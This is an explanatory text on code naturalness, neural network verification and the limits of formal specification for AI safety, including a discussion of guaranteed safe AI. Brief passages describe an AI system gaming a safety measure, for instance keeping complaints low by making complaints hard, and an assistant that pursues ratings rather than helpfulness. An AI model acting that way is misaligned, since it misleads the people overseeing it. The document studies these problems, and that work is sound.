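Modular structure is one explanation of why program analysis works on ordinary code. Another is that people write repetitive, predictable code, so a tool tuned to common patterns usually succeeds. Astrée, for example, relied on the repeated patterns in flight-control code. In 2012 researchers began to measure this predictability, which they call *naturalness*, with methods from the study of human language.

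### Bits per token

A *token* is the smallest unit of a program's text, such as a name, a number, an operator or a semicolon. A *language model* assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that does come next, that token costs −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. The *cross-entropy* of a text with N tokens is the average cost:

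```
H = -(1/N) * sum of log2 p(token | the tokens before it)
```

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the line `return total;`:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `total` | 1/32 | 5 |
| `;` | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 9 bits for three tokens, so the cross-entropy is 3 bits per token. This equals the uncertainty in choosing each token from 2³ = 8 equally likely ones. A lower cross-entropy means more predictable text, but the figure also depends on the model and its training data.

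The early studies used *n-gram* models, which predict each token from only the previous n − 1 tokens, using counts from training code. A 3-gram model estimates the probability of `<` after `; i` by dividing the number of times `; i <` occurs in its training code by the number of times `; i` occurs. A sequence that never occurred would get probability 0 and an infinite loss, so practical models reserve a little probability for unseen sequences.

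### Code against English

In their 2012 paper *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues proposed that programming languages are complex in theory, but the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive". They tested this on ten Java projects of about 62,000 to 1.5 million lines, C code from ten categories of Ubuntu applications, and two standard collections of English text. For each, they trained n-gram models on 90% of the lines and measured their cross-entropy on the other 10%.

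English needed about 10 bits per token when the model ignored context and just under 8 bits with long contexts. Java was far more predictable, with some figures below 2 bits. Eight bits correspond to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among only 4. Two or three tokens of context gave most of the improvement.

The gap also appears in programming languages other than Java. Casalnuovo and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, describe a difference of about 2 to 5 bits that persists across five programming languages, three human languages and several kinds of model.

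Java has a much stricter grammar than English, which might explain the whole difference in predictability. Hindle and colleagues therefore trained a model on each Java project and tested it on the other nine. Models predicted each project's code better when trained on that project than when trained on another. All ten projects share Java's grammar, so each must also have regularities of its own. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between Java and English is due to grammar.

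### Are faulty lines less predictable?

If ordinary code follows familiar patterns, an unusual line may be a mistake. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested this on 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They treated the lines each fix removed as faulty and compared them with other lines.

In fixes that removed at most two lines, the faulty lines had an average entropy about 1.7 bits per token higher than other lines. The difference fell to about 0.8 bits, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, when fixes that removed up to 30 lines were included, probably because large fixes also remove many harmless lines. Three projects in C and C++ gave similar results.

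In one example from the networking library Netty, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the same file used `trySuccess` three times. The repair cut the line's cross-entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. In another example, a programmer copied a line about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line was predictable because it repeated existing code, and the repair raised its cross-entropy by 5.75 bits.

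Cross-entropy alone was a weak guide to finding bugs. For a programmer who inspects 5% of the lines, ranking them by cross-entropy scored only 17% better than a random order. Declarations, for example, often contain new names, which gives them high cross-entropy even when they are correct. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line with others of its grammatical type and gave more weight to types that had often contained bugs. This raised the score to more than twice that of a random order, about as good as the pattern-based bug finders PMD and FindBugs.

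Combining the two methods helped further. The bug finders sort their warnings into priority levels, and ranking the warnings within each level by cross-entropy let people find more bugs for the same amount of inspection. A language model can help people decide which warnings to read first, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a line, and it can't certify that a predictable line is correct.

### How much of the regularity is syntax?

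*Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the regularity of code by counting tokens that the grammar largely dictates. In the example above, dropping the semicolon leaves two tokens that cost 8 bits, so the cross-entropy rises from 3 to 4 bits per token although the programmer's choices are the same.

Rahman (2018) found in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* that syntax, especially separators such as semicolons and brackets, makes up 59% of the tokens in a large Java collection, and that 40% of all two-token sequences end in a separator. Once Rahman and colleagues removed the syntax tokens, code was only slightly more predictable than English. They also found that technical discussions on Stack Overflow were about as repetitive as code, so comparing code with literature had also widened the measured gap in predictability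 between code and English.

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) nevertheless found Java significantly more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar in several ways. The two results are compatible, because a statistically significant difference can be small. The two studies also removed different things. Rahman and colleagues deleted every keyword, which discards some real choices, since a programmer who writes `while` could often have written `for`.

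Rahman and colleagues concluded that much of code's regularity lies in library calls and in how operations depend on one another. Calls to Java's standard library were much more predictable than English, because programmers open and close a file in the same way whatever the program is for. The researchers also turned programs into graphs of the dependencies between operations, which leave out punctuation and much of the wording. These graphs were more repetitive than the token sequences, and the most common 20% of them accounted for 80.6% of all uses.

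### Why people write predictable code

Researchers have proposed several causes besides grammar. Programmers write for human readers, copy existing code, and follow the conventions of a project or library.

The same computation usually has many correct forms. For integers, `i + 1` and `1 + i` give the same result, but programmers nearly always write the first. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that programmers prefer familiar forms because other people have to read the code. They rewrote Java and Python expressions without changing their meaning and found that the new forms were generally less predictable to a language model. Grammar can't explain this, because it allows both versions. Habit and copying could, since they also favour forms already in use. But in a separate experiment, people's preferences between equivalent forms tended to match the model's scores, which supports the idea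 that programmers choose familiar forms for their readers.

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* found repetition similar to that of code in legal and technical texts, instructions, and English written by second-language speakers. These texts don't share Java's grammar, but their writers had a narrow subject, a need for clarity or a limited stock of phrases, all of which are also common in programming.

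Conventions explain why standard library calls are so regular, but *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) describes sequences of function calls in general as highly unpredictable, perhaps because each project defines its own functions. The paper also attributes most of the cross-entropy of code to the names of variables and functions.

Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network to make them readable, so whether networks have any comparable regularity needs separate evidence.

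### From predictable to analysable

Predictable text can still have behaviour that is very hard to verify. Consider this loop, where `n` is a positive whole number of any size:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0: n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3*n + 1
```

The tokens and their order are ordinary, but whether the loop ends for every `n` is a famous unsolved problem, the Collatz conjecture. Deleting the two tokens `3*` from the last line barely changes the cross-entropy, but it makes termination easy to prove, because any odd `n` above 1 then becomes (n + 1)/2 after two steps, which is smaller than `n`.

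Unpredictable text can be easy to analyse. Replacing every variable name with random letters greatly raises the cross-entropy but does not affect an interval analysis, which ignores names. Since names account for most of the cross-entropy, much of what these studies measured has little to do with how hard a program is to verify. The regularity of program graphs is better evidence, because an analyser also follows how operations depend on one another.

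Even then, regularity helps a bug finder more directly than a verifier. Suppose an analyser has a 99% chance of handling each line of a program, independently of the others. In a program of 1,000 lines, a bug finder can still check about 990. A verifier must handle all 1,000 to complete a proof, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Real failures aren't independent, however, so repetition helps verification. An improvement that handles one common pattern works wherever the pattern occurs, as it did for Astrée. But Astrée's designers had to study why the analysis failed on that family of programs, because they couldn't have learned the reason from a low cross-entropy.

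### What obfuscation does to the measurement

Obfuscation can raise or lower cross-entropy. Suppose an obfuscator renames `total` in the earlier example to a random string to which the model assigns probability 1/4096, so the name takes 12 bits to encode. The line `return total;` then takes 16 bits instead of 9, or about 5.3 bits per token.

Suppose the obfuscator keeps the name but inserts the same ten-token opaque predicate before every statement. A model that has seen the predicate hundreds of times might assign a tenth of a bit to each of its tokens. The line and the predicate together then take 10 bits for 13 tokens, or about 0.8 bits per token. Unlike renaming, this makes the program harder to analyse, yet the text has become more predictable per token.

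The cross-entropy of obfuscated code also depends on the model's training data. It may be high under a model trained on ordinary programs and low under one trained on the obfuscator's output. High cross-entropy can help detect altered code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, cite evidence that simple n-gram models detect deliberately altered code better than some neural models do. But legitimate code from an unfamiliar project also has a raised cross-entropy, so a detector that relied on cross-entropy alone would raise false alarms.

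### Code written by language models

Language models learn to predict human code, so the code they write might be even more regular. Improta and colleagues tested this on 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C, comparing human-written functions from public projects with versions that three AI systems wrote from the same descriptions. They trained a separate n-gram model on each author's code and tested it on other code by the same author.

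DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in all three languages. In Python it averaged 4.31 bits per token, against 5.06 for human code. But GPT-3.5's Python averaged 5.26 bits, so AI-written code wasn't always more regular on this measure. The researchers then replaced all names and literal values with labels such as "variable" or "function". After this change, human code was the least predictable in every language. In Python it averaged about 0.95 bits per token, against 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder.

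The AI-written functions were also about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches, which should make them easier to analyse. Improta and colleagues suspect they were simpler partly because the models left out error handling and unusual cases. However, *code_transformed* (2025) found that Python code from every model it tested had more branching than the human solutions, while most models' C and C++ code had less.

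Improta and colleagues ran the same static analysers on all the functions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning about a possible defect, not counting security warnings. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20b for C.

| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
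| C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder, the most predictable author, had the highest share of warnings in Java and C and nearly the highest in Python. Many of its warnings concerned repeated habits, such as declaring parameters that the function never uses. In its Python code, more predictable functions tended to have slightly more warnings after the researchers adjusted for length. In human code, more predictable functions tended to have fewer warnings, as the work of Ray and colleagues would suggest, but the tendency was very weak.

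*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites a finding that higher entropy goes with less correct generated code. That doesn't contradict these results, because entropy there measures a model's uncertainty about its own output, which can be low even when the output repeats a bad coding pattern.

A count of warnings doesn't establish whether analysers work as well on AI-written code, since that depends on how many warnings are right and how many faults the tools miss. Improta and colleagues checked a random sample of warnings and found no systematic errors, but they didn't estimate the false alarm rate. Nearly half the warnings about human Python came from a single rule against using names that start with an underscore outside their class. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. The analysers also can't find faults in code they can't parse, and about 16% of Qwen's C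 functions were invalid or missing, compared with 4% of the human ones.

Most of these models are old. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen because earlier solutions had many problems. The analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its solutions and security problems in about one third. These rates can't be compared with those in the table, because the tasks were unusually difficult.

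## Verifying neural networks since 2017

In some ways, a neural network is simpler than an ordinary program. It has no pointers or callbacks, and a single pass takes a fixed number of steps. In many networks the only branches come from the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, x) for an input sum x. A unit is active if x is positive and passes it on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

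Verifying such a network means choosing a region of inputs and asking whether any input in it leads to a forbidden output. This question is decidable, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. If linear inequalities describe the region and the forbidden outputs, *linear programming*, a standard and fast method, can find a forbidden case for that pattern or show that there is none. A network with n units has at most 2^n patterns, so trying them all settles the question. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this method, but the number of patterns can make it impractical, since 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10^90.

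### Bounds and splitting

Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The network computes the absolute value of `x`, so if `x` lies in [-1, 1], `y` lies in [0, 1]. Interval analysis puts `h1` and `h2` in [0, 1] and therefore `y` in [0, 2]. If the specification requires `y` to be at most 1.5, the analysis raises a false alarm. As with `x - x`, it ignores the relation between two quantities, here `h1` and `h2`, that depend on the same `x`.

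Splitting the region at 0 restores the relation. For `x` in [0, 1], `h2` is 0 and `y` lies in [0, 1]. For `x` in [-1, 0], `h1` is 0 and `y` again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every input, so the combined result is exact.

In this example, one split settles both units. A unit is undecided if its sum can be either positive or negative within the region. In general, k undecided units may need 2^k cases, the same path explosion as in ordinary programs.

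Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, and ReLU(-x) never exceeds (1 - x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels `x` and leaves 1, so `y` is at most 1. Most leading tools carry linear bounds like these through the network layer by layer, a method called *bound propagation*. Each line leaves a gap above or below the true value, and the gaps add up in deep networks, so the tools split undecided units when the bounds are too loose.

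### Why the worst case is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard in the worst case as solving 3SAT. Moser and colleagues used 3SAT to hide constants in computer worms from static analysis.

The proof turns any 3SAT formula into a network. Each input is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and `1 - q` negates the statement `q`. For a condition that requires at least one of three statements to be true, the network computes:

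```
c = 1 - ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3)
```

If all three statements are false, `c` is 0. If one or more are true, the ReLU outputs 0 and `c` is 1. The network adds the values of `c` for all n conditions, and the total can reach n only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that can determine whether the total can reach n therefore solves 3SAT.

The proof must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The extra test that Katz and colleagues give for this doesn't work as printed, because it accepts 0.5, but it is easy to repair. For inputs from 0 to 1, `x - ReLU(2x - 1)` is 0 only at 0 and 1, so the specification can require it to be 0.

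Like Mairson's result about ML types, this one concerns the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to verify. Even networks built from 3SAT formulas can be manageable. The annual competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, includes 100 of them, made from random formulas with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100, within a limit of about 100 seconds per network. Formulas of that size are usually easy for ordinary 3SAT solvers too.

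### Collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

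Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs each inconsistency one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds made splitting the rest unnecessary. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three within the four-hour limit.

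Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property of a single network. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table.

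By 2026 these questions had become easy. Three tools solved all 186 questions in the competition within the limit of 116 seconds each. The questions covered four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The tools ran on a GPU, so faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 main benchmarks, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and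 propagates bounds but never splits, solved 46%.

Many of the image benchmarks concern *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer stays the same under any small change to the pixels of a given image. The table shows the winner's results on six benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
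| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The 94% depends on the choice of questions. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the questions, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out questions that simple bound propagation can answer, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

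VGG16 shows that the computation needed to verify a network depends more on how many units are undecided within the input region than on the network's size. If the region is small enough, most units stay active or inactive throughout. The VGG16 questions range from changing a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify, as the two versions of the absolute-value program did. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, much as an obfuscator rewrites code. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 questions in a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, although the time limit for the rewritten networks was three times the usual one. Of the other tools entered, one solved 68% and another 28%.

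A verifier's answer may also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers often treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. A network running on a computer rounds at every step, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't automatically hold for it.

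### Transformers and frontier models

Large language models are *transformers*, networks whose attention layers let each position in the input use information from the others. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so fixing which ReLU units are active no longer makes the network linear. Linear bounds still work but are less precise.

The designers of the vision transformers in the table limited them to two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Each verification question is whether changing every pixel by at most 1/255 of its range can change the model's answer. The winner solved 61.5% of these questions.

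Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 cases. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same score. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. Its 100% score is therefore weak evidence that anyone can reliably verify even these small transformers.

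*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. The main result is a 40% success rate for changes of up to 0.002. With a smaller safety margin, the rate was 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. The researchers widened the margin until no errors remained in their tests, which does not prove the method sound. Changes this small probably do not turn the input into any other text, so the result is little evidence of how GPT-2 responds to a different sentence.

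The leading AI companies mostly don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers in the table. A chatbot also runs its network again for every token it writes, so a proof about one pass covers only one token of a reply.

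### Compact proofs

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain how trained networks do their tasks by reverse engineering them. Tools like α,β-CROWN don't use such explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained small transformers with a single attention layer to output the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

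The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every input. If each input consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The proof gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number makes it 64 times longer.

A shorter proof uses the network's method, which is to give larger numbers much more attention and then copy the number that received the most. Attention takes a weighted average over the positions, so we don't need to try every combination. For each possible largest number, we can calculate which smaller number would interfere most with the right answer and assume it fills all the other positions. If the network is still right, it is right for every input with that largest number. A proof that considers numbers three at a time needs about 64^3 = 262,144 cases.

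The tradeoff is a looser bound on accuracy, because the proof has to assume the worst at each step, even when no actual input combines all of these worst cases. It may therefore fail to count inputs that the network gets right. In the extreme case, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is useless.

A better explanation allows a tighter bound for the same amount of work, so these proofs can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as building a verifier program from the weights and an explanation, then judging the explanation by how tight a bound the program gives and how little work the program does to reach it.

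Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". An explanation describes the weights only approximately and leaves small remainders with no visible pattern. Suppose 10,000 remainders each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof that doesn't account for each remainder individually must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 100. Later steps multiply such errors further.

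Gross and colleagues also had little success shortening the part of the proof about copying the chosen number. They studied a toy task and networks without the other layers that language models have. They say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

### Are guarantees for large networks realistic?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported this work, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. For example, one unit in an image network may detect curves by relying on an earlier curve detector. A proof that it works must also show that no other unit cancels the earlier detector's signal.

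ARC's second reason is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimals of π because they know of no pattern that would favour one, but nobody has proved it. The Collatz conjecture is similar. A network's behaviour could depend on millions of small effects that cancel only because they are unrelated.

Structure can make a proof very short. ARC gives the example of a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Proving this by brute force means checking 256 cases. But the lower half of the circuit is the negation of the upper half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does, so the output is always "true". If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function instead, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

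ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume that effects are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the network that finds the largest number, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But an estimate can be wrong if a connection goes unnoticed, which is a serious problem if someone has deliberately hidden one. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could similarly relax worst-case guarantees to typical-case ones.

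One possible response is to train networks to be easier to verify. *Certified training* uses gradient descent to optimize for tight bounds as well as correct answers, but it lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the two that had to tolerate changes of 8/255 per pixel classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90%. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only about 35% of the images. Even for these networks, some verification questions remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

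Another approach is to verify a small network that screens the inputs to a large one. The sentence classifiers in the competition could screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the specification requires the classifier to give the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, though many points in a box may correspond to no real sentence. The proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers or the chatbot.

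## Specifications that programs have and learned goals lack

Every verifier in the neural-network competition received a precise property to check, such as that no input within certain bounds leads to a forbidden output. Nobody knows how to write "this model does not try to deceive people" as such a property. Even if networks were small and simple and verifiers had unlimited speed, a verifier would still need a property to check.

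A specification for an ordinary program can be very short. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example "deadlock free", which means that a program's threads never get stuck waiting for each other.

### Where a bug finder gets its rules

Some rules come from the programming language. No correct C program follows a null pointer, divides an integer by zero or writes outside an array, so one checker can look for these faults in any C program.

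Other rules come from interfaces. Code that acquires a lock must release it, and code that turns off interrupts, the signals hardware sends to get the processor's attention, must turn them back on. *System-specific static bug finding*, a set of slides by Engler, Chou and colleagues, shows a Linux disk driver that turns interrupts off, tries to allocate memory, and returns without turning them back on if the allocation fails. A checker for this rule only has to track whether interrupts are on or off along each path.

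A large system can have thousands of such rules, and most are undocumented. Dawson Engler's group at Stanford, where Coverity began, therefore looked for a way to get the rules from the code.

### Rules inferred from exceptions

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, start with contradictions. A Linux driver contained code like this:

```
if card is null:
    print an error message that includes card->contrnr
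```

The first line checks whether `card` is null, and the second dereferences it if it is. A checker can report this without knowing whether `card` is ever null, because the two lines contradict each other. The checker found 79 such faults in one version of Linux and raised 26 false alarms.

Finding that two functions belong together takes statistics. A person supplies a template, such as "a call to A must be followed by a call to B", and the checker tries it on many pairs of functions. For each pair, let n be the number of times A occurs and e the number of times B follows it. The checker then computes

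```
z = (e/n - p0) / sqrt(p0 * (1 - p0) / n)
```

where p0 is the share of successes to expect from coincidence, usually set to 0.9. Suppose B follows A 999 times out of 1,000. The observed share exceeds p0 by 0.099, and the square root is about 0.0095, so z is about 10.4. The table compares this pair with three others that also have exactly one exception.

| Times A occurs | Times B follows | Share | z |
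|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | -1.9 |

A single exception in 1,000 cases goes to the top of the list of warnings, while one exception in two cases goes to the bottom because it is probably a coincidence. A person reads down the list until there are too many false alarms. Engler and colleagues had first treated every pair above a fixed score as a rule, but the results depended too much on the cutoff.

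In Linux, the pairing check found 23 errors and raised 11 false alarms. In one error, a sound driver acquired the lock on the whole kernel and returned through an error path without releasing it. Another check identified functions whose callers usually test for failure and reported the callers that didn't. It found 195 bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false alarms.

The method still relies on people to write the templates and to give functions names such as "lock" and "release", which the checker uses to choose promising pairs. It also assumes that programmers usually get things right. Engler and colleagues remark that if they don't, that is a far more serious problem than a few concurrency bugs.

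### What is missing for "does not deceive"

To check whether a chatbot tries to deceive people, we first need a formal statement of what that means. "Never outputs a false sentence" forbids honest mistakes and allows misleading truths, such as a real photograph with a caption that hides its context. "Never states what it believes to be false" is closer, but it still allows misleading truths. "Wants what we want" is harder still, because people want different things and can't list all of them. (Some undecidability arguments about AI avoid this difficulty by assuming a program that can judge whether behaviour is aligned.)

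If we agreed on a definition that mentions beliefs or goals, we would still need a way to find them in the weights. In a hand-written chess program, the goal is a piece of code that scores positions, and a programmer can point to it. A trained network has no such code, and researchers have no agreed method for reading goals from its weights.

Behaviour doesn't settle which goal a network has learned either. An assistant whose goal is to help and one whose goal is high ratings give the same answers as long as the raters notice every bad answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't single out one reward function, a numerical description of what an agent is trying to achieve.

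If two networks can compute the same function and still have different goals, then having a particular goal isn't a semantic property, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. That does little to make verification easier, because a checker that reads the weights would still have to know which patterns to look for.

Harm mostly happens outside the chatbot, whereas deception at least involves what the chatbot says. A null-pointer error occurs entirely inside the program, but a recipe with peanuts, harmless to most readers, can kill one who is allergic. To prove that a chatbot's advice never harms anyone, we would need a formal model of the people who read it and what they do next. Even a perfect definition of harm and a complete account of the chatbot's goals wouldn't give us that model.

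### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. They use the example of the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Its property would need to formally define how a person looks to a camera, which may be impossible.

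They propose specifying the car's behaviour instead, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This property doesn't mention the network, but the car violates it if the network's mistakes make the car drive too close to someone. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that analyses perception components this way, as parts of a complete system.

Specifying the environment remains a problem. Engineers may be unable to list all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic, let alone every way other drivers could behave. If the model of traffic lets the other cars do anything, the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest working out which assumptions the car's safety depends on and having the car check that they hold as it drives.

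*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions another way to deal with the environment, which is to verify that a system acts correctly given the information it has. This suits an agent that stores its information as explicit statements. With a trained network, someone would first have to find out what information it contains, which is as hard as finding its goals.

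Specifying the whole system works for the car because sensors can measure distance, but no comparable instrument detects whether a conversation has deceived someone.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

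The verifier can check the system's outputs before they take effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced them or read goals from its weights. However, the proof then depends entirely on the specification and the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from none at all to one that captures everything people want in every context. In between are hand-written rules for limited properties, and logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise concepts such as harm. A proof based on such a formula is only as reliable as the network's recognition of those concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a system required to keep complaints low could do so by making it difficult to complain. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Towards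 Guaranteed Safe AI* worried that most ways of avoiding what the specification counts as a catastrophe could still be highly undesirable.

For the world model, they suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is the idea behind abstract interpretation, and it has the same drawback. If the set includes every way someone might react to a message, then almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them. A smaller set may omit a reaction that leads to harm. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

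A world model can be useful without being perfect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the modelled world. Then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation requires a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get if the AI system creates situations that nobody has seen before.

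Dalrymple and colleagues give two main arguments that good enough world models are possible. First, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable AI system. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that the world is predictable enough to model. But the second argument shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps in the weights of a network that nobody can read, and verification needs a model that people or proof tools can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic version of it together, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic one. This research programme builds on partial results, and nobody has finished such a system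 for an open-ended environment.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

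Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion more complicated cells, possibly for years. The amount of data is another obstacle. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about a million times as much.

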